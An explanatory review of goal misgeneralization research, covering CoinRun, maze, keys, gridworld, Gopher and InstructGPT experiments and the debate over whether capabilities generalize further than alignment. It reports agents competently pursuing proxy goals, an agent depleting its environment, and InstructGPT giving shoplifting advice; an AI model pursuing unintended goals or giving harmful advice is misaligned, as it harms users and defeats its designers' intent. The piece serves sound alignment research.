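# Goal misgeneralization experiments as evidence that AI capabilities generalize further than goals

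## What goal misgeneralization is and which claim it is used to support

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the program still made its way skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

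In this failure, called *goal misgeneralization*, a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal that fitted its training as well as the intended one did. Langosco and colleagues took the term from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that reports the same pattern in other systems, including a language model.

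People now use both papers as evidence for the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment in AI systems far more powerful than the ones tested. The claim is that an AI's skills will carry over from training to new situations more widely than its pursuit of the goals its designers intended. *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attaches a condition that people often drop when they repeat the claim: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

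Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares named the expected event the *sharp left turn*. His *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) describes it as the point at which an AI starts to work very well in fields far beyond its training, such as physics or bioengineering, while its alignment fails to extend with its skills. An AI that rewrites its own code could take such a turn, but Soares does not require that. He has in mind intelligence general enough to be dangerous, of the kind that humans have and chimpanzees lack, and he argues for the prediction largely from human evolution. Whether experiments such as the one in which a program runs past a coin lend the prediction any support depends on what they demonstrate and on how strongly one interprets the claim that capabilities generalize further than goals.

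### Training by reward

Most of the experiments use *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. A program called an *agent* acts in an environment, here usually a small game, and receives numbers called *rewards*. The designers choose the reward so that the behaviour they want produces a high total. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. In these experiments the policy is a neural network, and the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

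An agent trained this way is not necessarily pursuing the reward. In CoinRun, the reward changes the network only during training, and the researchers then test a fixed network. They score it by adding up the reward it earns in the test levels, but this total does not affect what the agent does.

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later meets, such as the moved coin. Before the shift, "get the coin" and "go to the right" led to the same reward, so the reward did not favor learning either one over the other. "Go to the right" was a *proxy goal*, one that earns high reward in training because it correlates with the intended goal there, though it may not elsewhere. Shah and colleagues describe the general case, in which two settings of a network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) perform equally well on the training data but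 very differently on new data. Which setting training finds depends partly on chance, such as the network's random starting values, and partly on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a model and its training method to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

### Three neighbouring failures

Many trained systems fail after a distribution shift without pursuing any goal. In a *capability generalization failure*, the system loses its competence and does nothing coherent. For example, when Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view of its simulated world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made the same distinction in 2018, calling incompetent failures benign and competent ones malign. The difference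 matters because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, an incompetent agent can cause accidents but little else, whereas a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

*Specification gaming* is scoring well on mistaken feedback. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) attributes it to a poor choice of what to reward. Suppose the CoinRun designers had wanted the agent to get the coin but had attached the reward to the end of the level. An agent that ran past the coin to the end would then earn the full reward, and the fault would lie with the reward. In the actual experiment, only the coin earned a reward, so the agent that ran past it scored badly. Langosco and colleagues use this difference to separate the two failures, since a system that games its specification scores high on the training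 reward, while one that misgeneralizes its goal scores poorly on it. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in goal misgeneralization as correct but *underspecified*, because several goals are consistent with all of it. Applying the distinction requires knowing what the feedback was, so they leave open whether the harmful answers of InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI, count as goal misgeneralization.

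The third related concept is *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained model itself searches for whatever best serves an objective represented inside it. Early discussions of goal misgeneralization assumed a model of this kind. The two 2022 papers disagree about how mesa-optimization relates to goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues call it a type of goal misgeneralization, while Langosco and colleagues treat the two as distinct because a model might search on behalf of the correct objective and still choose undesirable means. Both agree that goal misgeneralization does not require mesa-optimization, and Langosco and colleagues add that their work does not demonstrate it. A network that runs to the right by something like reflex can therefore count as a case of goal misgeneralization. This matters when the experiments are cited in the debate over the sharp left turn, because Soares is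 talking about systems that optimize for something.

### Agents and devices

To justify attributing a goal to a network without looking inside it, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its behaviour, which they borrow from *Agents and Devices*, a 2018 paper by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. The behaviour could come from an *agent*, here in the narrower sense of something directed at a goal, or from a *device*, a fixed policy that maps observations to actions without a goal.

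Let τ (tau) stand for a *trajectory*, the record of what the system did in one run. Let R be a reward function, which here plays the part of a candidate goal, and let d be a device. The two explanations then assign these probabilities to the trajectory:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The term p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that something pursuing R would produce τ, and p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that device d would. The two η (eta) terms are *priors*, meaning how plausible each goal or device was before anyone saw the behaviour. Each sum adds up the probabilities for all the candidates, weighted by their priors, which makes each total a *mixture*. Langosco and colleagues' slides for the paper more plainly describe p_agt(τ) as the probability of the trajectory given that the policy is goal-directed, and p_dev(τ) as its probability given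 that the policy is not.

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average over the trajectories it produces in the shifted test environment. The inequality means that a mixture of goal-directed agents explains the policy's behavior better than a mixture of fixed policies does. The agent mixture can also be used to guess the policy's goal, because the probability of a candidate goal R is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

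Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid where the only moves are up, down, left and right. They scripted four kinds of behaviour. The misgeneralizing agent takes the shortest path to the square where the goal used to be, although the goal has moved. The agent that fails in capability has memorized a single route. From an unfamiliar starting square, it wanders at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the old route, which it then follows. For the agent mixture, they gave equal prior weight to every reachable square as a possible goal and allowed for random missteps. Their devices were much more limited and reacted only to the kind of cell directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal).

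| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust success | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The middle columns are negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation. For the misgeneralizing behaviour, the agent mixture scores 14.1 and the device mixture scores 30. If the logarithms are natural, the trajectory is roughly eight million times more probable under the agent mixture. For the capability failure, the agent mixture scores 72 and the device mixture scores 69, so neither explains the wandering well, though the device mixture does slightly better.

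The definition therefore sorts the cases correctly. But the researchers wrote these behaviours themselves to represent the categories, so the table tests the definition rather than showing what neural networks learn. Langosco and colleagues did not settle the CoinRun case with this calculation. Instead, they proposed a plausible proxy goal for their video-game agents and showed that the behaviour fitted it. They concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to write down and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

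### Could it have done the right thing?

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would cover any learning system, with or without rewards, and they based it on two ideas. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a language model's instructions or training the model a little further on a small amount of data. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in a setting if one can view that behaviour, without any tuning, as doing the corresponding task well. The second idea draws partly on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", and it does not require the model to represent a goal internally or desire anything.

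Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal.

Langosco and colleagues' definition lacks the first condition, which Shah and colleagues added because a model that is unable to pursue the intended goal has failed in capability. Suppose a warehouse robot has always fetched parcels from a lit shelf. Someone leaves the parcel in a dark corner where the robot's camera is useless, and the robot drives smoothly to the shelf. The agents-and-devices test would count this as goal misgeneralization, because the robot earns no reward and its driving looks purposeful. Shah and colleagues' definition would count it only if a little tuning would get the robot to fetch parcels from the dark. This concern may also apply to CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues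 write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", which sounds at least partly like a defect of skill.

Quick tuning is a loose standard (how quick, and with how much data?), and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

### An assistant that books flights

To show that goal misgeneralization doesn't depend on neural networks, the DeepMind paper uses a toy assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. The assistant scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops, and whether it includes a night flight, then books the flight with the highest score. It learns the weights by searching for any set that reproduces Alice's past choices.

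Alice's true weights on cost, stops and night flights are [-1, -5, -3], so she dislikes all three, and stops much more than cost. The assistant happens to learn [1, -5, 2], which is correct for stops but favors higher cost and night flights. The table gives the scores under both sets of weights for the two training choices in the paper, with cost in arbitrary units, and for an invented test pair that the two sets rank differently.

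| Flight | Score with intended weights [-1, -5, -3] | Score with learned weights [1, -5, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| **Training choice 1** | | |
| Cost 7, non-stop, night (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| **Training choice 2** | | |
| Cost 8, non-stop, night (Alice's choice) | −11 | 10 |
| Cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |
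| **Test pair (illustration)** | | |
| Cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| Cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

In both training choices Alice took the only non-stop flight, which the intended and learned weights both rank first. Her choices therefore give much more information about how she weighs stops than about how she weighs cost or night flights. With the weight on stops held at −5, they rule out a cost weight c below about −1.67 and a night weight below |c| − 5, but they allow all other values, including positive values for both. Neither flight in the test pair has a stop, so the ranking depends only on the cost and night weights, which training left loosely constrained. The intended weights rank the cheap daytime flight first, while the learned weights rank the expensive night flight first.

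The case meets the DeepMind definition, and the feedback contained no error. For this toy example, Shah and colleagues count setting the three weights by hand as "quick tuning", and by that standard the assistant is capable of booking what Alice wants. Its behaviour after the shift fits the goal [1, -5, 2] but not [-1, -5, -3]. It also fits [0.999, -5, 2] and many others, so the definition does not pick out a unique goal.

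The capability survives in this example because the designers built it in. They programmed the assistant to score the flights on any list and choose the highest-scoring one, and only the weights came from data. The example therefore assumes the asymmetry between capabilities and goals that the larger claim asserts of AI in general, so it cannot show whether systems that learn both together will have it too.

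### Three readings of the claim

People who write that capabilities generalize further than goals may mean any of three things, and the evidence they need differs a great deal.

The weakest reading of the claim that capabilities generalize further than goals is that this *can* happen. A single clear case establishes it, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues have also proved a general version. Call a game level *distinguishing* if a policy that pursues the proxy goal there can fall short of the best intended reward by more than some amount C. Suppose such levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of later use, and that training may stop at any policy whose average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best. If α is no greater than ε, then at least one policy that training would accept pursues the proxy goal perfectly in later use and falls short on the intended goal by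 more than βC. For example, if α and ε are 0.01, β is 1 and C is 0.5, such a policy falls short by at most 0.01 in training and by more than 0.5 in later use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they characterize the possibility of the failure and do not model inductive bias, so the theorem does not show how often training picks such a policy.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result about honesty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use a stricter definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires the agent to perform optimally on some other goal under every distribution shift and very badly on the training objective. They prove that no training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even with perfect feedback in training, though such a strategy could still work nearly every time.

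A stronger reading is that goals *usually* fail to carry over where capabilities do. Writers can easily slip into this reading from the weaker one. For example, *Institutional AI* (2026), a governance paper that cites the CoinRun and DeepMind experiments, gives their critical insight as "capabilities generalize while goals do not", with no "sometimes". There is a reasonable argument for the stronger reading. Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that goal misgeneralization needs, training varied enough to produce robust skills and a proxy that later diverges from the intended goal. They observe that almost every real-world problem requires the first and that complex environments commonly supply the second, but they also say that the two conditions are by no means sufficient. Showing what usually happens requires counting how often goals fail to carry over when capabilities do. A collection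 of goal misgeneralization cases cannot provide that count, because it includes only cases where the capability survived and the goal did not. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to display the failure, and they write that such examples give little information about how likely it is.

The strongest reading is that the gap *will* open as systems become far more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares assert this, and the sharp left turn requires it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the company Goodfire AI, argues that a model that acts smart in training will usually act smart elsewhere, increasingly so as models improve, but that the same does not hold for acting aligned. Others maintain that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, as Steven Byrnes records in his 2025 review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Evidence for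 the strongest reading would have to show a trend across levels of capability, or at least what happens to a goal when skill increases sharply. In CoinRun, the researchers moved the coin but did not make the agent more skilled.

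## The CoinRun, maze and keys experiments

Langosco and colleagues ran their experiments on games from Procgen, a suite of simple video games with randomly generated levels. Each agent was a neural network that received only the pixels on the screen. The researchers trained it on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on levels with one thing changed. The same kind of generator still produced the terrain and obstacles, so the agent had to apply its skills to new layouts but not to a new kind of task.

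The experiments used a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains two parts of the network together. The *actor*, or policy, chooses actions. The *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation, and the algorithm uses these estimates to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. In these agents, the actor and critic shared the layers that process the image.

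### CoinRun

Reaching the coin in CoinRun earns a reward of 10 and ends the level. In training, the coin was always next to the end wall, so an agent that runs past a moved coin could be following either the rule "move right" or the rule "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to distinguish between these explanations. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right.

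The critic had learned something different from the actor. The researchers showed it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall. An agent acting on these estimates would have stopped there or turned back. Langosco and colleagues call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

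This makes it hard to say that the agent has one goal. The designers rewarded the coin, the critic's estimates are high at the wall, and the actor runs right. These coincide on every training level, so training didn't correct the mismatch. But the critic doesn't choose actions, and its output has no effect on behaviour once training stops. Its high estimate at the wall is also only a prediction of reward, which was correct during training. The mismatch would matter more if training continued after the shift, since the critic's estimates would then shape the actor again.

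### Whether the agent takes any notice of the coin

An agent that runs to the end of a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues measured how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than this baseline predicts, even when every coin in training had been at the end of the level, so it seems to have been somewhat attracted to the coin.

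When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment at DeepMind, they trained agents from 10 random starting points and tested each on 1,000 episodes. The agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they collected coins only by bumping into them. This result disagrees with the original one, but the DeepMind agents also used a different training algorithm (V-MPO), had networks with memory, and trained on a pool of about 100 million levels. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and neither team tested which one does.

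In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained CoinRun agents with PPO, as in the original experiment, and wanted an agent to ask an expert for help when something unfamiliar appeared. When they used the agent's uncertainty about its next action as the trigger, the agent rarely asked for help when it met a coin in the middle of the level. It mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin.

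To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helper programs on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. The first, which received the screen image, called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second, which received only the activity in the next-to-last layer of the agent's network, called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

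That conclusion is a bit too strong. The second helper performed very well by asking near ledges, so it had little need to find the coin, even if some trace of the coin was there. But if the conclusion is right, CoinRun is more likely to be partly a failure of capability under the DeepMind definition.

### Cheese in the corner

The first maze experiment has the same structure as CoinRun. The agent is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the upper right corner of every training maze, but anywhere in the test mazes. The agent found its way through the new mazes to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

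They also trained versions in which the cheese could appear anywhere within a square region at the upper right. The version with a five-by-five region has become the most closely studied agent in this literature. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined both its behaviour and its network of 3.5 million parameters in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a project that Alexander Turner supervised. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate, so that the agent has to choose between them.

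It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. Predictions based on three distances (from the cheese to the corner, and from the fork to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line) were 82.4% accurate. The straight-line distance helped to predict the choice even after accounting for the number of steps, although only the steps matter to a mouse that has to walk around walls. The agent seems to be more strongly drawn to cheese that is visibly close.

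The team found 11 channels, out of 128 in one of the network's middle layers, whose activity follows the position of the cheese. They tested whether these channels influence the agent by replacing their activity with activity recorded in a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. This did not work for every location, and moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network probably has other cheese-tracking parts that the team did not find.

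Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which one it follows. One could also describe it as a single policy with two tendencies of varying strength. Either way, "it learned to go to the corner" is wrong for this agent. It could find the cheese, represented where the cheese was, and often went there, so an inability to see the cheese doesn't explain why it sometimes went to the corner instead.

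This does not transfer to the agent from the headline experiment. That agent trained with cheese that never moved, so it had no need to learn to track cheese, unlike an agent whose cheese moved around within a five-by-five region. Mini and colleagues report that agents trained with cheese regions one or two squares across did not pursue cheese outside the upper right area at all.

### A yellow gem or a red line

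In the second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not rely on its position. They then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem). This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but success if they wanted it to seek yellow things. The training reward is consistent with both goals.

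In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents and found a more mundane explanation for the agent's behaviour than that it had learned colour rather than shape. They first noticed that shrinking the image to the size the network receives made the lines disappear about half the time and the gems only about a fifth of the time. Agents still preferred the gem in a simpler maze without this flaw, so poor visibility does not fully explain the preference.

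Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting values and the training levels. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. Yellow on a screen is a mix of red and green, and the network receives red, green and blue as separate images. An agent can therefore find a yellow line from either the red or the green image, and training gives it no reason to use one over the other. The researchers suggest that agents relying on green follow the green line, which can look like a preference for shape. How strongly an agent preferred green lines to red ones explained just over half of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56), so other factors also affect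 that choice.

Most of these agents stayed competent whichever object they chose. The same training procedure produced similar skill each time, but the agents' preferences varied by chance. This is some of the most direct evidence that training can determine an agent's skill without determining its goal.

### Surplus keys

Langosco and colleagues' last game is a maze containing keys and chests. The agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, while test levels had twice as many keys as chests. At test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

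In the keys experiment, collecting keys is a means to the intended goal of opening chests. When chests were plentiful and keys scarce, collecting every key and opening chests along the way was a good strategy, and the agent kept using it after keys were no longer scarce. The harm is milder than in CoinRun because an agent that collects too many keys mostly loses time. It loses reward outright only when it leaves chests unopened, as it did when it tried to collect the keys displayed in its inventory.

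### Why training finds the proxy

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires both varied training and a proxy that later diverges from the intended goal. Without varied training, an agent tends to memorize sequences of moves that fail in new levels, so it has no general skill to use in pursuit of the wrong goal.

Neither condition explains why agents learn the proxy when the intended goal would have earned just as much reward. The researchers suggest two reasons. A proxy may depend on features that are simpler or that the network's inductive bias favors. Running right, for instance, doesn't require recognizing a coin, which takes up very few pixels. A proxy may also be *denser*, meaning that the agent achieves it more often and so gets more frequent guidance. Collecting keys is an example, since an agent needs a key before it can open any chest. The researchers also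 cite Singh and colleagues, who noted in 2010 that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it.

These explanations came after the results, and the experiments did not measure how easy each goal was to learn. Brown and Young (2026) made a more systematic attempt in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, either in one stage or in two stages with different objects. They let 108 agents choose between the objects in each of 276 pairs, most of which the agents had not seen in training.

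The choices turned out to be fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that the agent picks object A over object B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, even though the training reward did not require its choices to be consistent in this way.

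Their model of where the scores come from treats each object as a list of features. If training on a goal object g starts from zero and runs to completion, the model gives any other object x the value

v(x) = (1/τ) · (x · M g) / (g · M g)

Here M is a matrix that encodes how strongly each feature drives learning and how much the network confuses one feature with another, and 1/τ is the value of the goal object. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the network never confuses features. If colour and shape count equally, a blue cross gets half the value of the red one. If shape counts three times as much as colour, the blue cross gets three quarters and a red ring one quarter. The proxy an agent learns then depends on which features of the goal drive learning most strongly in that kind of network.

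In these mazes, agents' preferences usually depended more on shape than on colour, the opposite of what the yellow gem result suggested. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first training stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned to value the new one much less than it otherwise would have. They used only one type of network, one algorithm and one random seed per agent, and the seed clearly affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results. Still, a model fitted only to agents with one training stage predicted the preferences of agents with two, which would be hard to explain if goals generalized arbitrarily.

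### How much variety prevents it

The most direct remedy is to break the link between the proxy and the reward during training. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in varying shares of the levels. Randomizing its position in 2% of levels greatly increased how often the agent went for the coin, and larger shares increased it further. In the DeepMind replication, Shah and colleagues spread the training coins over the last 20% of the level, and the agents pursued coins anywhere in the level, even far to the left of the training positions.

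The agents' goal was harder to correct in the cheese maze than in CoinRun. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, from one square across to 16, the agents did better in fully random mazes. But they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, long after the exact corner had stopped being a reliable guide to the cheese. The CoinRun figures therefore don't establish a fix that works in every environment, though they do show that a modest change to the training levels can sometimes correct the goal.

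Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three small grid worlds to measure what share of training levels must distinguish the proxy from the intended goal to prevent misgeneralization. In versions of the corner maze and the keys game, agents given ordinary training misgeneralized until the share reached about 10%. In the third world, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization.

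### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Designers can add the right levels only if they know which proxy to worry about. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed a method that does not require them to know. It uses *regret*, the gap between the best reward possible on a level and the reward the agent's policy gets there:

regret(π, θ) = max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here π is the policy, θ the level and V the expected intended reward. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels, so rare levels have little effect. *Minimax regret* training instead aims to minimize the policy's regret on the mix of levels where that regret is highest. It is like training against an adversary that chooses the levels. If the agent runs to the corner regardless of where the cheese is, the adversary keeps the cheese away from the corner until the agent changes its behavior.

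They prove that a policy within ε of the best on this measure comes within ε of the best possible intended reward after any shift to another mix of the same levels. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and has a worst-case regret of zero. Any policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every mix, including the one it meets after training. The result assumes that the adversary can produce levels that expose the proxy and that the reward is correct on them, so it does not cover a shift that training could not have simulated.

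In the grid worlds, the researchers approximated the adversary with two existing methods. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them, and the other also makes small edits to the stored levels. In the corner maze, both prevented misgeneralization when only 1% of the underlying levels distinguished the two goals, and some versions did so with fewer. The editing method did best when the researchers supplied the exact best score for each level. With those scores, it prevented misgeneralization in all three worlds at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

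Outside such small worlds, the best possible score is usually impossible to compute, so the more realistic version estimates it from the highest score the agent has achieved on the level. In the keys game that estimate was too low, because an agent rarely reaches a high score by chance when there are few chests. The adversary therefore missed the levels where the agent was hoarding keys, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

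## DeepMind's further examples and later tests on language models

In the CoinRun, maze and keys experiments, researchers rearranged the game between training and testing. Shah and colleagues described five new examples of goal misgeneralization in a wider range of settings. In two of them, the agent's own actions cause the distribution shift. Two others involve language models, and the researchers count the last one only as a possible case.

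| Example | Intended goal | Learned goal | What separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monster Gridworld | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | The monsters are gone |
| Tree Gridworld | Chop trees sustainably | Chop trees as fast as possible | Few trees are left |
| Cultural transmission | Visit places in the rewarded order | Follow the partner | The partner takes a wrong order |
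| Gopher | Evaluate an expression with few questions | Ask a question, then answer | Nothing is unknown |
| InstructGPT | Be helpful, truthful and harmless | Be informative, even when harmful | The user asks for harmful advice |

### Shields after the monsters are gone

Monster Gridworld is a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gets a reward of 1 for collecting an apple and -1 for colliding with a monster. It gets no reward for collecting a shield, but when a monster hits an agent that carries one, the monster and the shield both disappear. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

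The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25 steps and tested them on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well in training. In the longer episodes, the agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting useless shields. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. They still collected some apples, so Shah and colleagues place the agents' goal partway between preferring shields only when monsters are around and always preferring them.

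Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200 steps. Longer episodes include stretches without monsters, in which a preference for shields reduces reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training on situations like these, where the proxy and the intended goal favor different behavior, can prevent misgeneralization. Even the 25-step agents had some evidence against the proxy, since apples always earned a reward and shields never did, but ignoring it reduced their reward only slightly.

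### Felling every tree

In Tree Gridworld, the agent never stops learning, so there is no separate test. It earns 1 for each tree it chops on a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees. When fewer than ten are standing, a new one appears with probability

r = max(r_min, r_max · log(1 + n) / log(1 + 10))

where n is the number of trees left, r_max is 0.3 and r_min is one in a million. The probability is about 29% with nine trees standing and 9% with one, but only one in a million with none.

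At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grid stayed nearly full. Every improvement in chopping brought more reward, which was consistent with both chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible. Once competent, the agent kept chopping even when only one to three trees remained, and it cleared most of the 256 copies of the grid it was training on. After a long period of almost no reward, it learned to chop only when at least seven trees were standing. When the researchers set r_min to zero, the trees never grew back and the agent could not recover.

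Tree Gridworld is the only one of the examples in which the agent's growing skill causes the failure. An unskilled agent cannot clear the grid, so the two goals lead to different behavior only after the agent has become good at chopping. The Monster Gridworld agent also changes its own surroundings, but only after its policy is fixed. The Tree Gridworld agent's skill remains narrow, however, and does not extend to a new kind of task as it would in a sharp left turn.

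This could also be a failure of knowledge, since the agent had little experience of sparse grids and may not have learned that regrowth depends on the number of trees left. Under DeepMind's definition, the case counts as goal misgeneralization only if a little tuning would have made the agent chop sustainably at that point. The agent's slow recovery does not show whether it would have, because an agent on an empty grid gets almost no reward to learn from.

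### A partner that leads the wrong way

The cultural transmission example uses an agent that another team had built to learn by watching others. In a simulated 3D world with obstacles, the agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gains reward for a correct visit, loses reward for an incorrect one, and can observe its past reward. In training, a partner bot that knew the order was sometimes present and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route.

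Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a bot that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. Random movement would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made the result much worse. The same agent had failed incoherently when its view was upside down, so it showed both competent and incoherent failure.

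The agent had the information it needed to notice the mistake, though it may not have known how to use that information. Shah and colleagues list its capabilities as crossing the terrain and imitating another agent, but the intended behaviour also requires abandoning a bad guide and finding the order by trial and error. If the agent had never learned to do that, the example is partly a failure of capability.

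### Gopher and InstructGPT

Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, shows the pattern without any reinforcement learning. The researchers gave it a prompt containing ten worked examples. In each example, a computer asks a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. The researchers did not change the model's parameters, so the examples in the prompt took the place of training.

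Gopher generally asked for the missing values and then answered when an expression had one or three unknowns, but it asked redundant questions when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user had replied. The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Gopher adjusted to one and three unknowns, so it was not simply copying the number of questions in the examples. Its behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering. The harm is trivial, but the case meets the definition of goal misgeneralization fairly well because the model could clearly do the sum.

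OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on human preferences to produce InstructGPT, which was meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 continued with more questions of the same sort, while InstructGPT gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues speculate that the additional training consisted mostly of harmless questions, for which the goals "be informative" and "be informative unless it is harmful" get the same feedback.

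DeepMind's researchers have good reason to doubt their example of InstructGPT giving advice on shoplifting. OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so the raters might have preferred the advice. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that ratings of such answers were noisy, with some raters favouring them and others not. The case is goal misgeneralization if the raters would have preferred a polite refusal, and specification gaming otherwise. Such questions become harder to answer as training data grows.

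### How the researchers found the examples

In the cultural transmission and InstructGPT cases, the researchers noticed the behaviour in systems that other teams had already built, so they did not have to induce it. For the Gopher case, they guessed that a model might come to treat gathering information as valuable for its own sake, and their first attempt produced this behaviour.

One of the researchers recalled that the grid worlds needed more adjustment. The team knew from the start which mechanism they wanted Monster Gridworld to display, but the agents first learned to run away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the team made the monsters faster. In other versions, the agents wandered about without much skill. Tree Gridworld started as a version of the same game for an agent that never stops learning, but the team could not find an algorithm that learned it, so they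 removed the shields to simplify it.

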